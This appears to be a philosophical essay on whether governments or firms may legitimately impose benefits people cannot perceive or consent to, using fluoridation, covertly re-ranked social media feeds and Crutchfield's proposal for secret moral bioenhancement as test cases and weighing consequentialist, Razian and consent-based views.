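# The democratic legitimacy of benefits that people cannot perceive or consent to

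## Which interventions are in question and what legitimacy means

Governments, companies and other organisations sometimes benefit people without those people noticing or agreeing to it. A water supplier adds fluoride to the mains to reduce tooth decay. A social media company could reorder what its users read so that they meet less hostility. Philosophers have also discussed a state secretly giving its citizens a drug that improves their moral conduct, though nobody can yet do this. Political philosophers and public health ethicists ask whether a democracy may permit such interventions. Researchers who study automated systems have recently taken up the question too, because software now determines much of what people see. There are four competing answers. The first is that a real benefit is enough. The second is that people must agree in some form, and the third is that the policy must be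 open to public knowledge. The fourth is that such interventions are wrong when no one can check the power behind them.

### The definition

All four answers concern imperceptible interventions: deliberate changes to people's bodies, surroundings or information that they cannot detect with ordinary attention. Such a change raises the question of legitimacy discussed here when it meets four conditions:

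- An agent, such as a ministry or a firm, makes the change knowingly.
- The change makes people better off by the standard that the agent invokes.
- The people cannot tell with ordinary attention that it is happening, what it does or who does it.
- They have not given informed agreement.

The definition requires a knowing agent, which excludes benefits that arise by chance. Groundwater in some regions naturally contains fluoride, and residents may have better teeth as a result, but no one decided this for them. The words "by the standard that the agent invokes" keep the definition neutral about whether that standard is the right one. A platform may judge its feed by how warmly users feel towards the opposing party, while the users care more about whether they enjoy reading it. The definition applies the platform's measure, so it includes this case.

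Ordinary attention is the attention people give to water when they drink it or to a feed when they scroll. A laboratory test would reveal fluoride that people don't notice when they drink. People can also feel an effect without detecting the change behind it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that used a browser extension able to re-rank people's feeds on X. When the researchers asked 1,256 participants whether the extension had affected their experience, 74.2% reported no impact, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. The figure is only a rough guide to how noticeable re-ranking is, because it includes control groups whose feeds the researchers did not re-rank. The participants had also given informed consent, so the experiment falls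 outside the definition, but it shows that a person may agree beforehand to a kind of change and then never notice it.

An intervention is imperceptible when people cannot detect it with their ordinary senses and attention, and secret when the intervener also chooses to keep its existence off the public record. A council can publish its decision to fluoridate water, for example, even though the water will taste the same as before. Some interventions are only partly disclosed. A platform might tell users that it ranks posts "for quality" without hinting that this means moving angry political posts out of sight.

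### Three test cases

People cannot perceive the fluoride in their water, but the public authority's decision to add it is on record. The fluoride is added in a low concentration, and every household on the same water main receives it. The practice has been studied and disputed for decades.

Piccardi and colleagues built one such intervention, which uses AI to change what people see in a social media feed. A language model identifies the political posts and checks each for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. The system moves posts that show at least four of these signs far down the feed, so users see them only after scrolling a long way. In the test case, a platform runs such a system on all its users, without telling them, to reduce hostility between them.

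The last case is a moral enhancer secretly added to the water. Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, defines moral bioenhancement as improving a person's moral attitudes, dispositions and motivations by biological means. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancers should be obligatory "like education or fluoride in the water" (quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate). Their later work moved away from compulsion, according to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*. Crutchfield (2018), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, went further than they had, arguing that a compulsory programme should be hidden. He mentions drugs in the water supply as a common example, but in his own scenario doctors give the enhancer to children at vaccination visits, without telling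 them or their parents or entering it in their health records. He places the technology somewhere between non-existent and nascent.

The enhancer would be delivered through the water supply, like fluoride, but it would be added secretly and would act on people's motives instead of their teeth. Savić (2025), in *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods*, imagines a version based on oxytocin, a hormone linked to social behaviour, that would reduce hostility and bias towards members of other groups. The feed has a similar aim, so someone who accepts the feed but rejects the drug must justify the distinction by the drug's route through the body, the degree of secrecy, who is acting, or how easily people could avoid it.

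### Consent, and why it is missing

Valid consent usually requires that a person has enough information to reach a considered decision, is free to refuse, and is competent, meaning able to understand the choice and make it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) examine the first two conditions for automated systems that make decisions about people. They count a choice as voluntary only if the person has reasonable alternatives.

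The obstacle to consent differs across the test cases. Users of the re-ranked feed cannot consent to the re-ranking because they are unaware of it. A resident who has read the council's notice about fluoride has the information but still has only one water supply. Filters and bottled water cost money, which supports Stone and Mittelstadt's point about automated systems that poor and marginalised people have the fewest reasonable alternatives, so involuntary arrangements affect them most. An infant in the same house lacks the competence to consent.

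Consent can be missing for different reasons, which matter because an intervener can address some of them but not others. Sometimes nobody asked for consent. A platform can ask users before it alters their feeds, and is responsible for the omission if it does not.

Other goods reach everyone or no one. Economists call a good public when its provider cannot exclude anybody from it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. Savić gives the standard example of herd immunity, which protects a whole population once enough of its members are immune. Fluoridation only partly fits this definition, because healthy teeth are a private benefit. But the supplier cannot treat the water house by house, so in practice the households on a shared supply either all get fluoride or all go without. If everyone had to agree, any one household could block it for the others, including those who want it.

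Asking for consent would also spoil some benefits. A patient who learns that a pill is a placebo may get less relief from it. Crutchfield's case for secrecy is different. He expects that if people knew about the enhancer, some would claim exemptions and others would refuse outright. The drug would still act on everyone who took it, but fewer people would take it. The secrecy therefore serves to prevent refusals, which is much harder to excuse than failing to ask because nobody thought to.

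Finally, some of those affected cannot give or refuse consent, such as infants, people with advanced dementia and people not yet born. Someone else can often decide for them. The children in Crutchfield's scenario have parents who could do so, but the parents don't know about the intervention either, so the children's inability to consent does not explain why it is kept secret.

### Legitimacy, justification and acceptance

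Even if the feed reduces hostility, a user could still ask what gave the platform the right to decide. Legitimacy is an agent's moral standing to make a decision for others, which is distinct from whether the decision is a good one. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that writers on automated decisions regularly overlook legitimacy, some by confusing it with public acceptance and others by confusing it with merits such as fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency.

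Stone and Mittelstadt separate these concerns using a scheme from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who asks of any power who holds it, how they exercise it and what they use it for. Accuracy and fairness belong under "how", the prevention of harm under "what", and legitimacy under "who". They give the example of a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly. Even if you have an excellent record with money, care about your friend and would make better decisions, you are not entitled to run your friend's finances.

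An act can therefore be justified, all things considered, even if the agent lacks legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. Preventing murder was reason enough for the regime to enforce that law, but the regime still had no right to rule. A secret enhancer that averted a catastrophe might likewise be justified in acting but lack legitimacy.

Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that Joseph Raz, Christopher Wellman and Richard Arneson instead tie legitimacy to results, so that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. The example of the friend does not quite refute this view. It persuades partly because most people see some value in making their own mistakes with money. This is less clearly true of water, because households on one main cannot each have their own policy and somebody has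 to decide for all of them. The example does show that good judgement about another person's affairs does not automatically confer a right to manage them, but it leaves more room for argument when the affairs are shared.

Public acceptance is also a separate matter. Social scientists since Max Weber have often used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that an authority is rightful, which is better called perceived legitimacy. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, writes in this tradition. He agrees with Stone and Mittelstadt that good performance does not amount to authorisation, but he thinks the missing element is recognition by the governed. Stone and Mittelstadt object to such accounts on the grounds that the governed can be wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. People also grow reluctant to re-examine an institution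 once it has become part of daily life.

The gap between belief and fact is even wider when people cannot perceive the intervention. Users who do not know about the re-ranking have no opinion of it, so a survey that finds them content with the platform measures their view of the platform they think they are using. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice. Stone and Mittelstadt grant that institutions need public support to continue, and that this need can push them to behave better.

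Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of legitimacy: consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. They find consent workable mainly where little is at stake. Public reason, John Rawls's idea that power must rest on grounds no reasonable citizen would reject, suits constitutional fundamentals but cannot settle matters of detail, such as how much hostility to remove from a feed. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits, without requiring them to vote on technical details. For example, legislatures authorise insurers and set the rules, and the insurers then calculate the premiums. Similarly, an elected council can order fluoridation and leave the dosing to engineers.

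### Input and output

In political science, Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws a related distinction from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy, or "government by the people", means that binding decisions should come from the authentic preferences of those they bind. Output legitimacy, or "government for the people", means that decisions should serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot.

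Scharpf thinks that neither input nor output arguments suffice alone. If the popular will were the only test, a minority would have no protection from a hostile majority. Requiring unanimous consent would protect it, but when preferences conflict, the search for consensus may block any effective solution. Output arguments are also incomplete, since somebody must define the common interest and stop officials from serving themselves. In *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem* (2013), Scharpf later gave output priority, on the ground that only service to the general interest and to justice can excuse coercion. He still called governments' dependence on elections the most important safeguard of output legitimacy, because voters can remove those who fail them.

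That safeguard works less well for benefits nobody can perceive. Voters notice unemployment but not a cavity that never formed or a quarrel that never started, so someone has to collect and publish the figures before voters can reward or punish anybody. Good output is therefore a weaker reason to set input aside than it would be for an ordinary policy. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds another category, "throughput", for the efficiency, accountability and transparency of the governing process between input and output, and its openness to consultation.

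Scharpf's terms need some adjusting here. He asks what could create a moral duty to obey a collective decision even against one's own preferences. Fluoride and re-ranked feeds affect people whatever they do, without requiring obedience, so the intervention itself needs justifying. People also largely lose the chance to disobey, which ordinary laws leave open.

### Whether the benefit is real

The definition takes the benefit for granted. Crutchfield assumes that his enhancer is safe, effective and necessary to prevent disaster, and concedes that these are demanding assumptions. Savić likewise assumes a compound that works predictably and safely, unlike existing ones. Philosophers may assume a benefit to isolate a moral question, but in practice a health ministry would have to establish it.

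Stipulating that an intervention is beneficial hides how much that judgment can depend on the standard used. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 consenting users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 United States election. Together, they reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant change. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported more negative experiences on the platforms. The result was a slight benefit by the standard of civic peace but a slight loss by the standard of the users' own experience. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence linking such hostility to political violence or to support for undemocratic norms, so even the civic benefit depends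 on a disputed theory of what endangers democracy.

This kind of doubt bears directly on legitimacy. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues, about the values built into AI systems, that when people do not know what is right or how to find out, no one can use being right to justify authority that might otherwise be illegitimate. Giving those affected a say is meant to provide the missing justification. A platform facing the trade-off in Stray and colleagues' experiment would have to decide whether a little less hostility is worth a somewhat less pleasant feed, and even exact measurements of hostility would not establish its right to make that decision.

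## The view that a real benefit is enough

People who hold this view judge power by what it does for those under it. If fluoride saves teeth at little cost and no feasible policy would do better, they think that is enough to give the council the right to add it. They differ over what to evaluate, and this affects how much they permit. Someone who judges whole systems of government by their results, for instance, need not approve of every helpful act by an official.

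### Results as the test of authority

Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, asks when governments may force people to obey them. He agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic, meaning that settled adult residents can become citizens, vote and stand for office in free elections. When democracy is legitimate, he argues, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. On this instrumental account, people are not owed an equal vote apart from its consequences, and if another system reliably served them better, that system would be the legitimate one.

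To pass the comparison with feasible alternatives, a secret programme has to do better than both no programme and the same programme carried out openly. Arneson's test also applies to a form of government over a long period. Officials who medicate people without telling them might do good on one occasion but still weaken the elections and public argument that make democracy work well. An instrumentalist can therefore oppose a secret intervention while accepting that it helps the people it reaches.

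The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more general theory, the service conception of authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. As Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz's answer starts from the normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority is legitimate if people conform better to the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Members want the club to run well, and if the board can judge better than they can how to achieve that, they do better by obeying it than by each deciding alone.

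Hidden interventions fit this theory badly, because they don't direct the people they affect. Raz holds that exercising authority means giving people duties simply by expressing an intention to do so. A council that fluoridates the water directs the supplier, but it gives the residents no duty. Raz also distinguishes authority from "naked power", whose holders claim no right to rule, and his examples are terrorising and manipulating a population. A ministry that secretly medicated its citizens could not tell them it had a right to do so without revealing the programme, so in Raz's terms it would be closer to naked power. Raz notes that people with naked power still usually claim that their conduct is defensible. A supporter of the secret enhancer could claim the same, but would need another theory to support the claim.

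One could drop the directives from the normal justification thesis and say that an intervention is legitimate if it leads people to conform better to reasons they already have. The moral enhancer fits this version well, because people already have reason to treat each other decently and the drug would make them do so more often. However, Raz adds two conditions that are hard for the enhancer to meet.

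The independence condition limits authority to matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. In Placani's example, a member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by leaving the decision to the board, but the condition might fail for a member for whom making that decision is an important exercise of autonomy. Most residents are probably just as indifferent to fluoride levels, though some feel strongly about them. The enhancer would change what people care about morally, which is a much stronger candidate for something they should decide for themselves.

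The other condition is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they can always do so, even when an authority acts openly. What reason requires is often vague, and people may have no way to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it themselves. A resident who has read the council's notice can at least look up the evidence on fluoride. People cannot assess an authority if they do not know it is acting, so a secret intervention fails the condition.

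Raz's theory therefore gives some support to publicly disclosed fluoridation and almost none to a secret drug. Many critics think that even this theory asks too little of governments. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities. According to the *Minnesota Law Review*'s summary of Raz's article, the most common moderate objection is that the theory overlooks the special bond between rulers and ruled that political authority requires. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create such a bond. He also accepts that his theory probably gives political authorities less authority than many of them claim.

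### Secrecy within consequentialism

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes alone, so they can defend a secret intervention without a theory of authority if it would do more good than anything else the agent could do. Henry Sidgwick worked out what this implies for secrecy in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. When other people learn of an act, they may copy it in circumstances where it does harm, or lose respect for a useful rule. Secrecy prevents those effects, so an act that would be wrong in public can be right in secret. Sidgwick saw that this doctrine would itself do harm if most people believed it, and he concluded that utilitarians should keep it fairly quiet as well, a position philosophers call "esoteric morality".

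Sidgwick knew that ordinary moral opinion rejects the idea, and he thought a society entirely of enlightened utilitarians would not need it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend him in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), arguing that esoteric morality is a necessary part of a consequentialist approach. Singer uses a mild form of similar reasoning in his book on global poverty, *The Life You Can Save* (2009). He proposes a public standard of giving that asks less of most comfortable people than he thinks morality requires, because he expects more people to follow a modest standard. He explains this in the book, so he hides very little, but he chooses what to advocate by its effects rather than by what he thinks is strictly true.

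Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. In it, an elite knows the real principle and manages a population that lives by simpler rules without knowing why. This works only if the elite can control what everyone else believes, and Williams thought that counted heavily against any theory that recommends such an arrangement.

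A consequentialist can reply that the objection gets much of its force from the comparison with colonial rule. Colonial governors served the colonising country and were wrong to think themselves superior, and consequentialists can condemn them for both. Consequentialists also have their own reason to favour openness, since officials who can act in secret are likely to overrate their judgement or serve their own interests. And a principle may be true even if it would do harm once everyone knew it.

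The people who decide whether secrecy is safe are also the people it protects from correction, and I don't see how this reply solves that practical problem.

Sidgwick's argument allows secret interventions in principle, but it also gives careful consequentialists reason to expect that few will turn out well.

### Crutchfield's argument for a secret enhancer

Crutchfield makes the most detailed case for a secret intervention, and he argues from the ethics of public health instead of from Sidgwick. He begins with Persson and Savulescu's idea of "ultimate harm", an event that wipes out humanity or leaves the survivors with lives not worth living. They fear that as people's cognitive powers grow, a single person will become able to cause such harm, and that only the moral enhancement of the population can prevent it. Crutchfield takes this for granted, along with the safety and effectiveness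 of the enhancer. *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* then proceeds as follows:

1. Compulsory moral enhancement is a public health measure, because it aims to protect a whole population from harm.
2. The values of public health ethics should therefore decide how to carry it out.
3. A secret programme does better than an open one on utility, liberty, equality and fairness. An open programme does better on transparency and solidarity, and perhaps on trust.
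4. Utility, liberty, equality and fairness matter more.
5. So if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be secret.

The conclusion is conditional, and Crutchfield points out that it "cuts both ways". Readers who find secrecy unacceptable can conclude that moral enhancement should not be compulsory, and should be either voluntary or abandoned. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), Crutchfield drops the condition and argues that everyone should receive an enhancer without knowing it.

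### Whether it is a public health measure

The classification matters because public health ethics allows more interference with liberty than individual medicine does. Crutchfield compares two patients whose diseases harm them equally, but only one disease is infectious. Officials may quarantine only the infectious patient, to protect others. He thinks people disposed to cause ultimate harm resemble the infectious patient.

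Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, questions whether the enhancer belongs in this category. His conditions draw on the Siracusa Principles, a United Nations document on when governments may restrict individual rights. A public health measure may restrict liberty to prevent harm only if:

- the harm is specific and identifiable;
- the mechanism that would cause it is identifiable;
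- direct empirical evidence shows that the threat is immediate or imminent, or would be without the measure.

Quarantine and vaccination against whooping cough satisfy all of these conditions. Zambrano argues that ultimate harm satisfies none of them, because it could be any of several disasters, nobody knows how it would come about, and there is no direct evidence that it is close.

Crutchfield's reply, *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, grants that the enhancer fails the conditions but disputes the conditions themselves. A tobacco tax restricts liberty, but any particular smoker may suffer one of several diseases or none, usually decades later. Tooth decay is also a distant harm, and people can prevent it in other ways. Officials may recall spinach from a region linked to food poisoning before they know which farm is responsible, and isolate someone with a new disease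 before they know how it spreads. If Zambrano were right, all these measures would be impermissible. Crutchfield adds that the conditions are vague about how specific a harm must be and how soon it must occur to count as imminent.

These examples show that Zambrano's conditions are too strict as stated, but they are weaker evidence that the enhancer is like a tobacco tax. Researchers could compare disease rates in smokers and non-smokers long before they understood how smoke causes cancer, and investigators can count the people who fell ill after eating spinach. Nobody has comparable figures linking ordinary people's moral dispositions to the end of civilisation. A weaker condition, that officials need some evidence for estimating the risk, would permit all of Crutchfield's examples and still exclude the enhancer for now. His examples are also public measures. Smokers know they are paying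 the tax and can vote for a party that would abolish it.

Austin-Eames agrees that Zambrano's conditions seem too strong, and suggests that whether a programme counts as public health matters less than either of them supposes. Either way, anyone choosing between a secret and an open programme would want to know how each affects utility, liberty and equality.

### Whether public health values favour secrecy

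Crutchfield's argument about utility is mainly about how many people are enhanced, since each person who refuses or misses an open programme leaves a greater chance of catastrophe. He also argues that secrecy would avoid some suffering, because people who don't want enhancement would have their wishes frustrated either way, but would know it only if the programme were open.

On liberty, Crutchfield argues that an open programme would need penalties for refusal, such as taxes, exclusion from parts of social life or, in severe cases, prison. A secret programme would need none, because nobody would know there was anything to refuse. He adds that it would make ultimate harm less likely, and that "dead people have no liberties". On equality and fairness, he argues that rich people could afford to pay the penalties in an open programme, and that doctors who disagreed with it might decline to give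 the drug, whereas a secret programme would reach everyone alike. Some people, particularly psychopaths, would change more than others, but he compares this to a higher rate of tax and does not consider it unfair.

Much of Crutchfield's argument counts one advantage several times. A secret programme reaches more people, which Crutchfield lists as a gain in utility, as a gain in liberty because the dead have none, and again as a gain in health. The remaining argument about liberty is that people need not be threatened if they do not know what is happening to them. In a book, Crutchfield goes further and claims that an intrusion reduces people's liberty more if they know about it. Austin-Eames replies that ignorance removes no obstacle and gives people no more control, so it only makes them think they are freer than they are.

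Crutchfield's argument about equality has a similar weakness. Robert Sparrow objects to moral enhancement in general on egalitarian grounds, and warns in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014) that even a bogus science of enhancement could lead to arbitrary inequalities in political power or help authoritarians to rule. Crutchfield answers that a secret programme would treat all its recipients the same, and that any inequality between them and the administrators comes from compulsion, which an open programme would also involve. But secrecy adds another inequality, because a few people would know that the programme exists and everyone else would be unable to question them about it.

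Crutchfield concedes that a secret programme is worse for transparency, and that an open one might create more solidarity because people might unite to protest against it. If people discovered a secret programme, their loss of trust could destabilise the government, but he replies that ultimate harm would destabilise society too. He says critics have the burden of proof because utility, liberty, equality and fairness have been more central to moral and political philosophy than transparency, trust and solidarity, but he offers no method for ranking these values.

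This approach weighs transparency against other goods, but some of Crutchfield's own sources make it a requirement. He takes his list of values from several published frameworks for public health ethics. Ross Upshur's has four principles, one of which is transparency. James Childress and colleagues allow officials to override a value such as liberty only under certain conditions, including public justification. A programme that fails a condition is ruled out however well it does in other respects, so these frameworks would not permit a secret enhancer. In his 2021 book, Crutchfield responds that transparency is not necessary. He cites, among other evidence, research suggesting that many people are happy for officials to make policy out of sight, provided they can look into it if they wish. Austin-Eames points out that people could not look into a secret programme.

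### How much risk secrecy removes

Austin-Eames's main objection is that Crutchfield compares the wrong things. An open programme would make ultimate harm somewhat more likely than a secret one would, but not certain. So although preventing ultimate harm might well be worth a loss of transparency and trust, whether secrecy is worth that loss depends on how much it reduces the risk.

He illustrates this with an imaginary programme that disguises Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. He cites an Office for National Statistics figure that only 3% of people in the United Kingdom refused a Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021, so the deception would have raised uptake by about three percentage points at most. He thinks this gain would probably not have justified the loss of transparency and trust, especially given the possible consequences if people had found out.

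The analogy is helpful but imperfect. Each unvaccinated person adds a little to the spread of a virus, whereas Crutchfield fears that one unenhanced person could destroy everything. A small number of refusals might therefore matter much more. How much more depends on how dangerous each of those people is. If *n* people remain unenhanced and each has the same independent chance *p* of causing the catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an open programme would miss two million people and a secret one 200,000:

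| Chance that each unenhanced person causes catastrophe | Risk with an open programme | Risk with a secret programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 in a million | 86% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Secrecy makes a large difference only in the middle row. In the top row there is little risk to remove, and in the bottom row even the secret programme misses too many people. Crutchfield recognises this last possibility, saying that if a programme had at most a 1% chance of working, catastrophe might be coming anyway and there should be no programme. The case for secrecy would be stronger if the people who refuse were more dangerous than average, as Crutchfield suspects of those who would not volunteer. But the argument works only if the real world is something like the middle row, and nobody knows which row describes it.

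Austin-Eames also questions the claim that knowing about a compulsory enhancer would cause suffering. Some people would hate knowing, but others might be glad to become better parents and friends and to expect less crime and racism. Nobody has measured which reaction would be more common, so he recommends asking the public how it would respond to an open programme.

### Whether secrecy harms autonomy less

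Crutchfield claims that a secret enhancer would respect autonomy at least as well as an open one. He understands autonomy as governing oneself by one's own desires and values. This requires independence (nobody manipulates one's reasoning) and authenticity (the desires and values are one's own).

Crutchfield argues that secrecy makes no difference to independence, because the drug is the same whether the programme is secret or open. He also doubts that it would violate independence at all. Psychologists have found that people judge a public health programme differently depending on how the options are worded, and that people who have just found a dime in a phone booth are more likely to post a letter that a stranger seems to have lost. If influences like these do not destroy autonomy, he sees no reason why a drug with a similar effect should.

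He thinks authenticity is a reason for secrecy, because people who knew that a drug had given them new values would find it hard to embrace those values, while people who did not know would regard them as their own.

Zambrano disagrees on both points. Only people who know about the drug can examine their new desires and decide whether to accept or reject them. To test the claim about authenticity, he imagines an evil genius who secretly makes people morally worse. The victims would believe their new desires were their own, so by Crutchfield's standard the desires would be authentic. Zambrano finds this implausible because another agent deliberately implanted the desires.

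Crutchfield accepts the result. He says everything in our minds comes from outside us, through evolution or experience, so if outside causes made a desire inauthentic, no desire would be authentic. He compares the evil genius to a shop that puts watermelons by the entrance and so makes customers want one. On independence, he replies that people often cannot resist an influence even when they know about it. Two identical grey squares still look different against different backgrounds after someone has explained the illusion. If people could reject the drug's effects, the drug would not work, and there would be no reason to impose it.

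The watermelon comparison leaves out that shoppers can see the display and walk past it, and that the shop is not trying to change their character. There are also possible standards of authenticity between Crutchfield's and the one he attributes to Zambrano. For example, a desire might be authentic, whatever its cause, if the person would still endorse it after learning where it came from. By that standard, Crutchfield's own argument counts against secrecy. He expects people who learn about the drug to have trouble accepting their new values, which suggests that secretly enhanced people have values they would disown if they knew about it.

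Crutchfield's replies are also in tension with each other. In earlier work he argued for secrecy partly because knowing about the enhancement would defeat it. But if the drug works like the grey-squares illusion, it would still work on people who knew about it, and secrecy would serve only to prevent refusals. He comes close to admitting this at the end of his reply, where he says that an open programme may be preferable if people are helpless to resist the enhancement, and that the question is partly empirical.

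Austin-Eames accepts neither side's argument. He doubts that people could reject deep moral desires just by learning that someone had put them there, any more than they could reject their eye colour. But he also thinks Crutchfield's standard must be wrong, because under it a brainwashed person's beliefs would be authentic as long as the brainwashing succeeded. He prefers an open programme because people can refuse it. They may be fined or imprisoned for refusing, but they can decide for themselves whether to accept the penalty, whereas in a secret programme someone else has made that decision for them.

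This argument is stronger than Zambrano's because it does not depend on how the drug works or on any theory of authenticity. It is not decisive, since Crutchfield could answer that each refusal endangers everyone else. Austin-Eames accepts that a large enough risk might outweigh the right to refuse, but maintains that nobody has shown the risk to be that large.

### How certain the benefit must be

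Crutchfield's case depends on the claim that the cost of ultimate harm is "indefinitely high", so that no harm done in preventing it could outweigh it. If this were literally true, any reduction in the risk, however small, would justify any amount of deception. But Crutchfield says that a 50% chance of ultimate harm seems enough to trigger the programme and a 0.1% chance seems too little. Since he accepts that a risk of extinction can be too small to act on, he has to say how much secrecy would reduce the risk. Austin-Eames asks for this figure, and nobody has it.

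He worries less about uncertainty over the drug itself. A drug might be only 80% certain to work, or have a terrible side effect in one person in ten, but he argues that such doubts apply equally to secret and open programmes and so rarely change which is better. In fact they count more against a secret programme, because doctors will find a side effect harder to trace if the drug appears in nobody's health records. Anyone who acts in secret therefore needs to be more certain of the benefit beforehand than someone who acts openly.

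The assumption that only moral enhancement could prevent ultimate harm is just as important and no better established. Crutchfield mentions the alternative of many separate programmes to control weapons, limit climate change, protect democratic institutions and so on, but says only that it is not clear they would be easier to implement. If these programmes could work, the secret enhancer would have to do better than all of them together. Even on his own assumptions, Crutchfield claims only that secrecy is preferable, not that it is necessary.

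The argument works only if the benefit is real, no open alternative is adequate, secrecy greatly reduces the risk, and the secret is likely to be kept. The objections do not defeat the premise that a grave enough threat can justify restricting liberty, or the prediction that some people would refuse an open programme. But Crutchfield's claims that secrecy is better for liberty, equality and autonomy are not defensible as stated.

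Fluoridation is much easier to justify on this view. A council can publish its decision and still treat the whole water supply, so it gains little from secrecy and does not need to defend it. It does need evidence that fluoride does more good than harm. Re-ranking a feed in secret is harder to justify, because a platform could ask its users first. The platform would have to show that asking would lose most of the benefit, and that the benefit, which was slight in Stray and colleagues' experiment, was still worth the deception.

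Even if the benefit were certain, the question of who may provide it would remain open. Crutchfield says that governments could run the secret programme, but that his argument does not require any particular person or group to do so. A company or a private circle of scientists would do as well if it could distribute the drug secretly. He even suggests that the administrators might take the enhancer themselves, which could strengthen their moral motivation to keep the secret. This is consistent if only results matter, but it leaves the question of legitimacy unanswered for anyone who thinks that managing a friend's money well gives you no right to take it over.

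## The view that people must agree in some form

A friend can give you the right to manage their money by agreeing to it, and some philosophers think governments and companies need people's agreement in the same way. People rarely give full consent to a change they cannot perceive, so anyone who holds this view has to say what could replace full consent. The candidates are silence, what people would have said if asked, a decision by elected representatives, approval afterwards, and agreement in advance to a class of interventions.

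### Why agreement matters

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are by nature free and equal, so no one comes under another's political power without consenting to it. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) argues that consent matters because autonomy is valuable, and he distinguishes two concerns within autonomy. Non-alienation means living by commitments that are deeply one's own, and sovereignty means having the last say over certain matters, whatever one decides.

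Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, and he may even agree with her about his health. But if he insists and she still refuses, she overrides him on something that is his to decide.

An imperceptible intervention can raise one of these concerns without the other. Fluoride does not interfere with most residents' deepest commitments, but a resident may still want a say in whether it is used. The moral enhancer raises both concerns because it would change people's commitments without asking them.

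### Silence as agreement

Locke knew that most people never expressly consent to their government. He held that anyone who owns or uses part of its territory consents tacitly, even by lodging there for a week or travelling on the highway. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no real choice about staying. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on board, although others carried him onto the ship asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

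Silence counts as agreement in some settings. A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), describes a chairman who announces a change to the next meeting and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Their silence counts because they know they are being asked, know what silence means, and can object easily and without much harm to themselves.

A council that announces a fluoridation plan and invites objections comes fairly close to getting residents' agreement. But a single objection will not stop the plan, and avoiding the fluoride costs money, so silence is weak evidence of agreement. A platform would probably point to its terms of service. Users who accept terms that mention ranking have agreed to some kind of ranking, but that hardly amounts to agreeing to a programme that hides political posts in order to change how they feel about their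 opponents. Users also express no view on the programme by continuing to scroll, because they haven't heard of it.

Tacit consent cannot support the secret enhancer at all. Hume's passenger at least wakes up and finds that he is on a ship.

### What people would have agreed to

John Rawls made imagined agreement central to modern political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents or idea of a good life. He used this method to find principles for basic institutions, not to approve particular policies. Officials could still borrow the idea to claim that residents would have agreed to fluoride if someone had explained it to them.

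Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose I own a painting and don't know that it is valuable. If you had offered me $100 for it on Monday, I would have accepted. On Tuesday I learn what it is worth. You cannot make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday, because I never actually agreed to sell it.

Enoch adds a second difficulty. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because, say, she wants to go on living. But that wish already seems a good enough reason to give her the blood, so the imagined agreement appears to add nothing.

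He answers this by comparing her with another unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who would refuse blood on religious grounds. The transfusion would do both patients the same amount of good, yet the cases clearly differ morally. The doctor also doesn't need to know why the first patient would have agreed. She might fear death, feel a duty to her family or want to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor's permission to treat her seems to depend on the fact that she would have agreed, whatever her reason, so imagined agreement does matter morally.

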